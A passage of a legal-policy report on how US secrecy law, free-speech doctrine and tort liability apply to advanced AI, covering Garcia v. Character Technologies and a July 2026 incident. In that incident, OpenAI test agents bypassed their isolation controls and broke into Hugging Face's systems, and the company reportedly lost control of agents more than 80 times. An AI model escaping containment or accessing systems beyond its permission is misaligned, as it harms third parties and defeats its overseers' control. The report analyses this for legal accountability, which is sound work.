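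Even a developer that applied would lose little control over its product. A secrecy order on a new training method would stop the company from publishing the method, and perhaps any weights that revealed it. The company could probably still sell access to a hosted model trained that way, because customers cannot learn the method from the model's answers.

### Nuclear-weapon information from a model

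The Atomic Energy Act applies without anyone filing an application. LawAI points out that an advanced model might produce Restricted Data by drawing inferences from public information, even if nobody designed it for weapons work. The definition does not depend on who or what produces the data, so a model's answer that contained a workable weapon design would probably count as Restricted Data. Warren's view that a new combination of public facts can be secret supports this, since language models are good at combining public facts. The California and New York laws, by contrast, exclude publicly available information.

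The government would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or give another country an advantage. LawAI thinks this could be hard to prove in advance for a general-purpose model. Officials could make the proof easier by testing the model and telling the developer what they found, much as the Energy Department warned *The Progressive* before suing. A developer that asked the department to check the accuracy of its model's nuclear answers would take the same risk as the magazine did.

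A court order covering a hosted model would probably be narrow. The government asked *The Progressive* to delete certain passages rather than abandon the article, and a court could similarly order a developer to block answers about weapon design but let it keep selling the model. Such an order would still go further than the state safety laws, which let developers choose their safeguards.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot remove a weapon design by deleting a passage, as a magazine can. The Atomic Energy Act covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and the government could argue that weights incorporate a design if a user can get the design out of them. The developer would reply that the weights contain no document describing the design, only the ability to write one. If the government won, the developer would have to keep the weights private or remove the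 knowledge from them in a way that users could not easily reverse.

LawAI describes a more ambitious use of the Act. The Energy Department already runs a permit system for access to Restricted Data. It could issue a rule declaring that models which fail certain safety tests are likely to be able to produce such data, and then require permits for them. LawAI considers this somewhat unlikely without new legislation, and a court would probably ask whether Congress meant a 1954 nuclear law to authorize the licensing of AI models. The rule would also have to stay tied to nuclear information, because the Act does not cover a model that helps with pathogens or cyberattacks but contains no secret information about atomic weapons.

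### What a law classifying AI would need

Mark and Scher find that no agency now has the power to classify privately produced AI research, so Congress would have to grant that power explicitly. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

Congress would first have to choose how information becomes secret. If it copied the Atomic Energy Act, everything within a defined category would be secret automatically, and researchers would have to judge whether their work fell inside it. If it copied the patent system, an official would issue an order about a particular piece of work. The researcher would then know what to withhold, but officials would have to see the work first. Patent applicants submit their work voluntarily, so Congress would have to create a new requirement for AI developers and universities to submit papers or weights before publishing them.

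The category would be easier to define for weights than for research. A statute could cover weights above a stated level of training computation or tested ability. Research has no similar boundary, because a method that makes training cheaper helps hospitals and hackers alike. Even for nuclear weapons, whose designs have few peaceful uses, Congress found the original secrecy too broad. In 1954 it opened more nuclear research to industry and let officials declassify data whose release posed no "undue risk". An AI law would need similar provisions from the start, since private companies do most AI work.

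It would also have to work quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review and public comment on a major regulation can take up to 240 days: 90 for review before the comment period, 60 for comments, and 90 for review afterward. That is about as long as CAISI's May 2026 estimate of the gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the frontier. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. Some exemptions exist for military matters and emergencies, but an agency that relied on them would risk a lawsuit over whether they applied.

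### Whether such a law would survive in court

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too. An order against publishing it would therefore have to meet Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which they think would take hard evidence. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the demonstrated destructive power of hydrogen bombs. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers and found no clear precedent for restraining speech over a speculative risk, even an existential one.

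The government could now present a court with test results for particular models, which are better evidence than a general prediction. Those results would help more in cases about model weights than in cases about research. A paper about a training method causes harm only after somebody uses it to build a model and somebody else misuses that model, so the damage is neither direct nor immediate.

Restrictions on releasing model weights are easier to defend legally. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, and they expect courts to accept a carefully designed rule requiring a licence to release them. An automatic, permanent ban on publishing a whole category of weights would lack the safeguards of such a rule, including the government's duty to justify each refusal.

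Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that future harm can justify such a licence. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher compare an open-weight release to such support because it would give dangerous people resources they lacked. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that the ban covered only speech directed to or coordinated with the listed groups, whereas a developer that posts weights offers them to everyone.

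Some critics object to secrecy even where it is lawful. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told Warren that national security depends on open debate and that secrecy is oppressive and ineffective. Warren replied that citizens can debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb. This answer is less persuasive for AI, because outside researchers often need technical details to check a company's safety claims. An official could also classify a paper that exposed a flaw in a model the government was using.

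Congress could instead punish disclosure afterwards, without authorizing injunctions. The special presumption against prior restraints would then not apply, although a court could still apply strict scrutiny. A large company would take the threat seriously because its executives could be prosecuted and it could lose its business. But a trial can spread the secret further. Mark and Scher explain that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because they might have to reveal more classified information in court.

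### What secrecy controls before and after release

Unlike an export control, a secrecy law could stop a developer in San Francisco from giving weights to a customer in Chicago. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosure to "any person", whether or not a border or a foreign buyer is involved. It also lacks the EAR's exemption for published material, because it is meant to prevent publication. A similar law for weights would therefore bind an American developer before an open release, while the release can still be stopped, but it would hardly affect hosted models.

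Secrecy can work well while everyone who knows the secret keeps it. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement badly and ruled graphite out. Because nobody else published the correct result, they relied for the rest of the war on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher tell this story to show that scientists chose secrecy before any law required it.

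The *Progressive* case shows how quickly that advantage can disappear. The injunction bound the magazine and those working with it, but it did not stop a newspaper from publishing, which made the order pointless. With model weights, the second publisher might be a laboratory in Beijing, which an American court cannot realistically punish. Once that laboratory released an equivalent model, the government would find it hard to argue that an American release would cause irreparable harm, and the American developer could ask the court to lift the order.

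A secrecy order might still be useful for the delay it causes. Warren observed that time itself can matter with weapons of mass destruction, and a few months could let hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that a new model can find. But a leak of weights would do more damage than the 1979 leak, because readers of the hydrogen-bomb article still needed a large industry to build a bomb, while someone who downloads the weights needs only a few servers to run the model.

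## Tort liability for what a model says: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Officials use export controls and secrecy orders to stop a disclosure before it happens. Tort law mostly works afterwards, by making whoever caused an injury pay for it, so developers have a reason to prevent injuries. It doesn't require a foreign party or a declared emergency, so it applies to a company in San Francisco that serves a customer in Chicago. It also needs no new statute, because state courts developed most of it case by case. But if a chatbot's words caused the harm, the developer can raise the First Amendment as a defence.

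The best-known test of that defence is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the suit to proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the case.

### What an injured person has to prove

The most common tort claim is negligence, which has four elements. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes damage his lungs. He must show that the developer owed him a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered actual damage.

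Product liability can be easier to prove because it is usually strict: the seller of a defective product pays even if it was careful. Suits against AI companies mainly allege a defective design or a missing warning. Depending on the state, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a safer one was feasible and worth its cost. Florida also lets bystanders sue if their injuries were foreseeable. But the plaintiff must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, and the usual examples of products are physical goods such as cars and water heaters.

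Either claim is harder to win when a user deliberately hurts another person. Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for someone else's crime, and they ask whether the company could have foreseen it.

### Why a private lawsuit raises a free-speech question

The First Amendment can limit damages suits between private parties. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained factual errors about him. The Supreme Court rejected Alabama's argument that no government action was involved, because a state uses its power when its courts apply its law to make a newspaper pay. The Court held that a public official can recover for a false statement only if the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

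*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, argues that fear of damages would silence AI developers even more than newspapers. Unlike a newspaper editor, a developer cannot review everything its model might say before it is published, so it would block whole subjects. Salib draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that a company that can't predict an answer isn't speaking when the model gives it. How much the public loses also depends on the subject, since a chatbot refusing all medical questions would be a serious loss, while one refusing detailed questions about nerve agents would inconvenience very few people.

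Even if a model's output is speech, the Constitution may not protect all of it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, notes that some states make it a crime to tell somebody to commit suicide. Damages also avoid the presumption against prior restraints, because courts award them after the speech has occurred.

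### The order of May 2025

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her son Sewell Setzer became dependent on the app, his mental health declined over several months, and he died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the company's model. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

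In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case without a trial, so Judge Anne Conway had to take the complaint's factual allegations as true. She dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The company's main defence was that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots say. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom a state barred from buying. But she found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared the app to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without showing that they were alike in the ways that matter. Conway also relied on a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Justice Barrett asked whether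 any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to a language model. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have tried again with more evidence.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he writes that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. He also thinks the defendants gave up some of their strongest arguments, which concern a company's own right to publish, by emphasising users' right to listen. A developer that argued instead that its training choices are its own expression might do better before another judge.

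### Separating the design from the words

Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. She held that Character.AI is a product when a claim concerns a defect in the app itself, but not when it concerns the ideas or words the app conveys. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these alleged defects made the harmful conversations possible, and that the conversations could not have happened without them. She cited a Florida ruling that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

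Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does, and because design is part of a developer's expression. His criticism is stronger for a filter for indecent content, whose absence is a defect only if certain words are harmful, than for an age check, which can be described and built without mentioning any of the chatbot's answers. The mannerisms are somewhere in between. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) likewise finds no clear basis for distinguishing product from speech when the words themselves cause the harm.

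Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That argument became weaker a month after the order, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their users' ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal until a case ends. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE urged the court to allow an early appeal. Instead, on 7 January 2026 the parties gave notice of "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", quoted in *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies settled several other families' suits at about the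 same time. Conway's order therefore binds no other court, though lawyers on both sides still cite it.

### Section 230 and the later suits

AI companies may have a second defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but not Facebook. A service loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

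The Section 230 defence looks weak for a chatbot because it composes its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected. A developer could reply that its model rearranges what other people wrote, an argument that is most plausible when a chatbot summarises a web page. Even where Section 230 applies, it may not cover design. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees California's social-media addiction cases, held that it protects decisions about publication but not about design.

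FIRE cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Many of those against OpenAI are now coordinated in one proceeding in the Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which includes a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. National Law Review expects that the court will have to address both the speech defence and Section 230. Some rulings so far have been procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge let one family's suit continue alongside a related suit in state court (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

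The lawsuits closest to the risks covered by the state safety laws concern an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT explained to the accused gunman how to operate his weapons and told him when the student union was busiest. To counter a possible Section 230 defense, she argues that OpenAI develops ChatGPT's content itself (Wood, 2026, *Wrongful Death Lawsuit Accuses ChatGPT Of Helping Plan FSU Mass Shooting*). OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*).

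OpenAI has argued in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of facts (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow answered in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company. On 25 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). No appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects a chatbot's maker from such claims.

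Defamation suits over AI output have had mixed results. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against a radio host who sued over an accusation ChatGPT had invented about him, partly because he had not shown that the company was at fault. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its AI's statements about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These cases may not predict how courts will treat dangerous instructions, because defamation concerns false statements, while dangerous instructions do harm when they are accurate.

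Congress could settle whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Such a law could also narrow Section 230, but it could not remove a First Amendment defence.

### A victim's case over help with a weapon

Suppose a man spends several weeks asking a hosted model for help with a weapon. The model gives him material help that he could not easily have found elsewhere, and he injures a dozen people. One of them sues the developer. (With so few victims, a large developer could probably pay the damages, which would not be true of a catastrophe.)

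If the court decides that the model's answers are not speech, she has an ordinary tort case. She must show that the crime was foreseeable and that a reasonable developer would have prevented the model from helping, or that the model's design was defective. The reports that SB 53 makes large developers publish could be useful evidence, because a developer whose own tests showed that its model could help a novice make a weapon would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable. She must also prove causation. OpenAI's reply about public sources would matter here, since a man who could have found the same help in a library might have carried out the attack anyway.

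If the chatbot's answers are speech, Garcia has to deal with older rulings about books and speeches. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became so ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable because only the physical book was a product, not the ideas in it, and the publisher had no duty to check those ideas. Other courts have reasoned similarly about games and films that allegedly led to a suicide or a killing, and Character Technologies cited such rulings in its defence (AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*).

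Under *Winter*, the victim would have to base her claim on something other than the information. She could argue that the developer failed to monitor accounts or ignored its own warnings. Claiming that the model lacked a filter for weapons questions would be riskier, because that amounts to saying it should not have given certain answers. She could also try to distinguish the case on the ground that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, whereas a developer builds the system that composes the answers. The judges in *Winter* accepted that aeronautical charts are products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. A model that works through a user's particular technical problem is arguably more like a tool than an encyclopedia.

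Of the older cases, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the most helpful to victims. A hired killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued its publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended the book to help criminals. The court warned that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that somebody could misuse the information it published.

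The victim would therefore probably need to prove that the developer intended to help with violence. She could prove this against someone who sells a model advertised to criminals, but would struggle to against a company that trains its model to refuse such requests. The outcome is less clear if the company knew that this particular man intended violence. Federal criminal law forbids giving someone information about making a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime, so Congress evidently thought that knowing one recipient's intent was enough. A court might accept the same standard for damages, though it would have to decide whether a company "knows" about messages that only its software has processed.

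The victim would find it almost impossible to meet the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are directed to inciting imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court applied this rule to a suit for damages. The man in the example planned for weeks, so no lawless action was imminent, and a model that answers technical questions may never encourage anyone to act. The victim's best reply comes from *Rice*, where the court held that *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate crime in general terms but not detailed instructions for committing it.

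The question Conway left open therefore largely determines what a victim must prove about the developer's state of mind. If free-speech protection applies, the victim may need to show intent or something close to it. Otherwise, carelessness is enough for negligence, and strict liability does not require even that. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) adds that some limits within tort law may also block claims over harmful information.

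### Hosted models and published weights

A company that hosts a model can see what its users ask and can cut them off. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it. According to her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". If she proves this, OpenAI will struggle to claim that it knew nothing about him. Her claim would also depend more on the employee's decision to restore the account than on what ChatGPT said.

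A court can also order a company that hosts its model to block a user's account. In April 2026 a California judge required OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had suspended it the day before the woman sued.

When liability depends on what a company knows, a company that never looks at its users' conversations is liable for less. Negligence law can correct this by treating the failure to monitor as careless in itself. Conway's order supports that approach, since she found a duty of care partly because the defendants were "in a position to control" the risk.

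Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the risk, because it cannot see conversations or close accounts. A victim would therefore have to argue that releasing the model, or releasing it without adequate testing, was careless. She might also have trouble showing what the model said, because any record would be on the attacker's computer. The developer would compare itself to the publisher in *Winter* because it gave everyone the same file, although whether weights are speech is unsettled. It might also argue that someone else had modified the model before the attack.

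Conway's ruling on Google helps such a developer a little. She held that a company does not supply a component of someone else's product just by making similar technology public. She let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to Character.AI and helped integrate it. Goldman reads the order more broadly and worries that anyone who provides a model for other companies to build on could be strictly liable for what those companies make. On the narrower reading, a developer that posts weights and does nothing more would have a reasonable defence, while one that helps a business customer adapt them would be closer to Google's position.

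Someone injured through an open-weight model may still be able to sue the company that ran it. An American cloud provider that sells access to Kimi K3 can monitor and suspend its users much as OpenAI can, so a court could hold it to a similar duty of care. If the attacker ran the weights on his own machines, the victim could sue only the attacker and the developer, a laboratory in Beijing from which it would be very difficult to collect an American judgment.

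## Tort liability for large-scale harm: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Breaking into someone's computer is conduct, not speech, so the First Amendment gives little protection to a developer whose AI system does it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, with little supervision. The intrusion caused fairly little harm, but it shows what the victim of an attack by an AI system could claim, and it helps show whether the prospect of paying damages would make a developer careful enough to avoid a catastrophe.

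### The facts that matter for liability

OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and chose the conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was evaluating the models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards, and that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired outside investigators and went to the police (Cameron, *The five-day gap*). It did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The agents read five customer datasets, apparently related to hacking tests, and some search query records, but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).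 Hugging Face's losses therefore seem to be mostly the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. A complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) alleges that agents in the test environment had reached the internet by 26 May. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. Much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's technical report, which a plaintiff could use as evidence against the company.

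### What Hugging Face could plead

Lawyers quoted in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expect most suits over rogue agents to allege negligence, and note that each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. OpenAI's decision to resume the tests would be strong evidence of carelessness. OpenAI might answer that its precautions were normal for the industry. When California later sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Courts consider what an industry usually does but may find the whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

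A bigger obstacle is the rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak at a gas storage facility had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone working there or damaged their property. Courts adopted this rule because one accident can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people.

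Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses because the agents entered its own machines. It could argue that a server it has to rebuild is damaged property. OpenAI would reply that the hardware works as well as before. The rule does not defeat every claim of this kind. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines sue the security company CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass over a faulty update that crashed Delta's computers. But a company that only lost a day's work because it relied on Hugging Face would probably recover nothing.

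Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, can also apply to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent Intel's staff thousands of emails criticizing the company. California's Supreme Court found no trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down, and it did not count the staff time they wasted. Hugging Face has a stronger case, since it had to rebuild its machines. But this kind of trespass requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

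The same problem affects claims under computer-crime laws, which otherwise suit Hugging Face well. California's Penal Code section 502 and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) both let victims sue and recover certain costs of responding to an intrusion, so the rule on financial loss matters less. But the CFAA generally requires the defendant to have accessed a computer intentionally, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, likewise ask whether a company can be liable under the CFAA when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The CFAA also excludes suits over negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would be alleging.

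Schneier compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after a graduate student released it in 1988. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI, however, can argue that it meant its agents to stay inside the test environment.

A California law in force since January 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This would help Hugging Face with a negligence claim, because OpenAI could not answer a claim about its own precautions by blaming its agents. It would help less with a claim that requires intent or knowledge, because Hugging Face would still have to prove that element.

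Strict liability would not require proof of the defendant's state of mind. It applies to defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider, among other factors, whether it is uncommon and whether a serious risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying this doctrine to advanced AI.

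Evidence that OpenAI was careless would support a negligence claim but weaken a claim of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. If better isolation would have kept the agents in, the activity was dangerous mainly because OpenAI did it badly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), an appeals court refused to impose strict liability for shipping a toxic chemical by rail, because ordinary care could have prevented the spill. OpenAI's claim that every major laboratory faces the same challenge helps it against negligence, but also supports strict liability because it suggests that reasonable care may not be enough. The strict liability doctrine is also mainly about physical harm, so clean-up costs would again be hard to recover.

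### The suits so far

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law. To show knowledge, LASST claims that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

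LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the intrusion. That argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue under this law if it diverts staff time to respond to an unlawful practice that threatens its mission.

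California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

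The state seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

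The state's second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. It lets a state act against a continuing danger without proving that it lost money itself. Courts disagree about how far the claim extends. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to require former lead paint manufacturers to help pay for removing the paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to a company's sale of opioids.

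Other plaintiffs want courts to stop development. On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits allege that the companies know of "no reliable method" to control their systems, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If proved, this would also support strict liability, because it would mean that careful developers cannot remove the risk. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November.

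Developers could again raise the free-speech defence against such broad orders. An order to keep agents out of other people's computers restricts only conduct, but developers could argue that an order to stop research and new releases is a prior restraint on speech.

### Why the threat of damages deters too little

Suppose a developer's next model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer has only $50 billion, it can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay only $50 million. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent the harm.

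The gap changes what the developer will spend on safety. Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $200 million on better testing. That would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so for society the testing is well worth its cost. But it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $25 million, so a developer that cared only about damages would not pay for it.

The next table keeps the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent and the developer's assets at $50 billion.

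| Harm if it happens | Expected harm | What the developer expects to pay | Share of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |

Investors value the largest developers at far more than $50 billion, but much of that value is future profit that investors would no longer expect after a catastrophe, so less of it would be available to pay damages. Executives have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their own safety. The calculation shows only that the threat of damages adds little to those reasons when the possible harm is very large, not that executives will ignore the risk.

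For smaller disasters, the rule on financial loss can matter more than the developer's assets. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of equipment and cost other businesses $8 billion in lost trade, a court might make the developer pay only the $2 billion, even if it could afford the full $10 billion.

### Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

A court cannot collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, but it can collect a large sum after a smaller accident. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, therefore proposes letting courts add punitive damages in a smaller case if the developer's conduct also risked harm too large for anyone to pay for or insure. The damages would be higher if the precautions that could have prevented the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

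In the example above, the developer expects to pay $950 million less than the expected harm. Suppose the same conduct also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident that does $20 million in damage. To make up the shortfall, a court would have to add $9.5 billion ($950 million ÷ 0.1) to the damages for that accident. The developer's total expected payments would then be about $1 billion. If the $200 million of testing halved both risks, it would save the developer about $500 million, so the developer would now pay for it.

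The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the cases Weil has in mind. It did little damage, but similar failures of control in a more capable system could do much more. Better isolation would help against both kinds of incident.

The Constitution may not allow such awards. In this example the punitive damages are 475 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the damage would satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But those losses would have fallen mainly on the people suing or on similar victims, whereas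 a catastrophe would affect everyone.

State law is another obstacle. To get punitive damages in a California tort case, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Weil would drop this kind of requirement for uninsurable risks, but doing so would probably take a new statute.

The awards would also depend on numbers that nobody knows. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, the same calculation would give $950 million. At 1 per cent, it would give $95 billion, nearly twice what the developer owns. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of 100, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

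Weil's proposal does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first, and it works only if a victim is willing to sue. It might also make near misses harder to discover. OpenAI published a detailed report on the intrusion when it faced no such award, but a company that might owe $9.5 billion would have a strong reason to reveal as little as possible. The proposal would work better alongside the incident reporting that the state laws require.

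### When a stranger commits the crime

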